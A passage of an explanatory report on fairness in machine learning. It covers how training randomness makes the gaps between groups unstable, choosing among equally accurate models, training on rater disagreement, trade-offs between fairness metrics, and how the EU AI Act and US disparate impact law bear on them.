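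Most studies report group gaps from a single training run. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data. The average gap between men and women in sensitivity and false positive rate varied widely between runs, while overall performance hardly changed. The gap remained unstable even when they weighted the examples to correct for unequal combinations of group and label.

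The order of the training examples was the main reason the gaps between groups varied. The gaps rose and fell together in runs with the same order but different starting weights (a correlation of 0.94), but not in runs with the same starting weights but different orders (0.04). High-earning women, the smallest combination of group and label, were the most likely to receive different predictions from one pass through the data to the next. The examples the network saw last had a strong effect, so the researchers could shift accuracy from one group to the other by reordering the examples in a single pass.

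Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap after each of many passes through the data in one run, which takes less computation than training the model repeatedly. In their tests, 200 passes gave much the same spread of gaps as 200 separate runs. The shortcut is useful for small networks that train for hundreds of passes, but developers often fine-tune large models for only one or a few, which leaves too few measurements to compare.

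*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found a similar problem in speech recognition. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained speech model on 460 hours of recordings with six random seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 4.7 points across the seeds. The usual confidence interval from a single run was only 1.8 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the randomness of training.

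They also varied how much the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained about 90%. Standard accuracy checks would not have revealed the unstable models, because error rates on held-out recordings like the training data differed by only 0.04 points. On a more varied collection, error rates differed by 8.6 points. With 960 hours of more diverse training data, the seed mattered less on most measures.

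If σ is the standard deviation of a gap across seeds, the gaps of two models trained once each must differ by about 2.77σ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The number of runs per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d is about

15.7 · σ² / d²

The gap of the news site's language model has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across ten seeds. Detecting a two-point difference between its gap and that of a similar model would take seven runs of each. Ginjala and colleagues warn that estimates of the standard deviation from six runs are rough, and that it changes with the training data.

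### Choosing among equally accurate models

If models with the same accuracy have different gaps between groups, developers can choose the one with the smallest gap. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. It finds that choosing from this set at random gives a much less fair model than searching for the fairest one.

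A model's selection rate for one group can change substantially with little effect on overall accuracy, which leaves room to search for a fairer model. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and a tenth of B each have a 48% chance of repaying a loan. The most accurate rule rejects all of these applicants. Accepting them raises B's selection rate by 10 percentage points but raises the error rate among them only from 48% to 52%. Because they make up 5% of all applicants, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points.

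Dai and colleagues' set contains every possible list of predictions for the people in a dataset, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. It therefore shows how fair predictions could be in principle, and the models developers can train may be less fair. The model that looks fairest among hundreds may also rank first by luck, so developers need to check its fairness gap on new test data.

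Some scholars would rather choose a model from the set at random. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes the argument that if all lenders use the same model, they all reject the same applicants, whereas random choice would give those applicants a chance elsewhere. That argument concerns individuals who are repeatedly unlucky, but random choice does little for a group that most of the models serve badly.

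### Training on disagreement instead of majority votes

When raters disagree, developers usually train on the majority vote, which discards the minority's view. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (October 2025), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues tested whether keeping the disagreement makes models fairer. One of their methods, soft labelling, trains the model to predict the share of raters who chose each answer. Another repeats each example once per rater, with that rater's label.

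The researchers fine-tuned two language models on social media posts that three people had each rated for offensiveness, and on requests for legal help that lawyers had sorted by area of law. They grouped the posts by the people they targeted and the requests by the people seeking help. For each group, they measured performance on examples involving that group and on all other examples, then divided the lower score by the higher. They averaged these ratios into a single fairness score.

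On the posts, the four methods that kept disagreement generally improved performance, and fairness did not change significantly in seven of eight comparisons. On the legal requests, both performance and fairness improved significantly in six of eight.

To see whether minority votes caused the improvement, Kurniawan and colleagues varied their influence. They made each answer's training probability proportional to

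votes^(1/τ)

When the vote is two to one, τ = 1 gives the majority 67% and the minority 33%. Lowering τ to 0.5 changes the split to 80% and 20%, which is closer to a majority vote, and raising it to 2 changes it to 59% and 41%. On the legal data, fairness was low when τ was small and rose as τ increased and gave minority votes more influence.

The result depended on how the researchers combined the groups' scores. Compared with training on majority votes, keeping disagreement seldom reduced fairness when the settings treated all groups alike, but it significantly reduced fairness about half the time when they gave priority to the lowest-scoring groups. Kurniawan and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as comparable in the second case, but the reduction is a real disadvantage for anyone mainly concerned with the worst-served group.

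The study groups the people described in its data rather than the raters, so it does not test whether a classifier agrees equally with different groups of raters. A minority vote may also come from any rater, including one from the largest group.

### What the model should match

The news site chose to measure its classifier against each age group's own judgments. The case for requiring the classifier to agree equally with both groups is strongest when a label records a reaction. If the site wants to know which comments drive readers away, only readers' reactions can make a label correct, and neither age group's reactions count more than the other's.

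Equal agreement still leaves much undecided. Suppose groups A and B each consider 200 of 1,000 comments toxic but agree on only 160 of them.

| Comments flagged | Sensitivity, A and B | Wrongly flagged, according to A and B | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 160 that both consider toxic | 80%, 80% | 0, 0 | 80 |
| Those 160 and half of each group's other 40 | 90%, 90% | 20, 20 | 80 |
| All 240 that either considers toxic | 100%, 100% | 40, 40 | 80 |
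| A's 200 | 100%, 80% | 0, 40 | 80 |

The first three options treat the groups equally and produce the same number of disagreements, yet the third removes 80 more comments than the first. Requiring equal agreement rules out following A alone, but the site must still decide how strict to be.

Raw agreement with the labels can also mislead when one group's labels are more reliable than another's. If the site's language model scored 71% on both groups' labels, its corrected sensitivity would be about 79% for younger readers and 85% for older ones. Equalising the raw scores would therefore serve younger readers worse, because their labels are more reliable. It makes more sense to compare each group's score with the best possible score for that group.

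The alternative is to require equal error rates across groups, measured against one standard. This suits tasks with a factual answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour, and it can also suit moderation if the site has a clear written policy. The model then does not have to match the judgments of prejudiced raters. However, somebody has to set the standard. A majority vote may only reflect the largest group's view, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested on such labels can reproduce the majority's perspective.

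Even with a factual standard, we still have to choose which errors to equalise. Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have the disease, a positive result is right 89% of the time for A and 67% for B. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the condition being predicted is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect. Equalising the rates of disease in the training data does not remove the conflict, because the rates still differ among the patients who later take the test. Equal sensitivity is the better aim if a missed case does the most harm, but if the treatment is dangerous, it matters more that a positive result is equally likely to be right in both groups.

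A model can also predict how opinion divides, for example that 60% of younger readers and 30% of older ones would call a comment toxic. This preserves minority views and makes it obvious that the cut-off is a policy decision. However, testing such a model requires many ratings per comment, and the site still has to decide whether to remove the comment or leave it up.

Others would give priority to raising the lowest group score. Developers can't meet this goal by making the model worse for the better-served group, as they can with any equality target. But if a group's score is low because its labels are unreliable, developers could spend years trying to fix a model that has no fault.

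### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 amendments, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is intended to be used. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases and take measures to prevent and reduce them.

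None of this requires equal numbers. A dataset split evenly between men and women could still fail the test if all the women were under 30, and one that reflected a small group's true share could pass. Article 10 also covers labelling and requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* shows that the Act's preamble calls for representative labels as well as representative data. Where labels are judgments, that could reasonably include the choice of raters.

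van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes Article 10 as a duty to evaluate datasets. Tests of the trained model come from other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, those instructions must include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The list of technical documents in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, in its version of May 2026, is firmer. It includes the degree of accuracy for specific groups, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed test reports.

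Under the Act, developers should therefore measure how a high-risk model performs for different groups, but these provisions set no maximum gap between groups and do not specify which errors should be equal. They also do not require repeated runs or estimates of label reliability, so a developer could report group accuracy from a single run with a favorable random seed.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the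 changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

Measuring errors by ethnicity or health requires sensitive personal data, whose use EU law restricts. The law already let developers of high-risk AI systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The new Article 4a makes testing easier by extending this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

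Under American law on credit, housing and employment, a disparate impact claim starts from a system's decisions. Dai and colleagues described a three-stage test for such claims in January 2025. A plaintiff first shows that the system gives opportunities to different groups at different rates. The company may reply that the system is a business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. Balanced training data would not answer such a claim, and an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups could help the plaintiff prove it.
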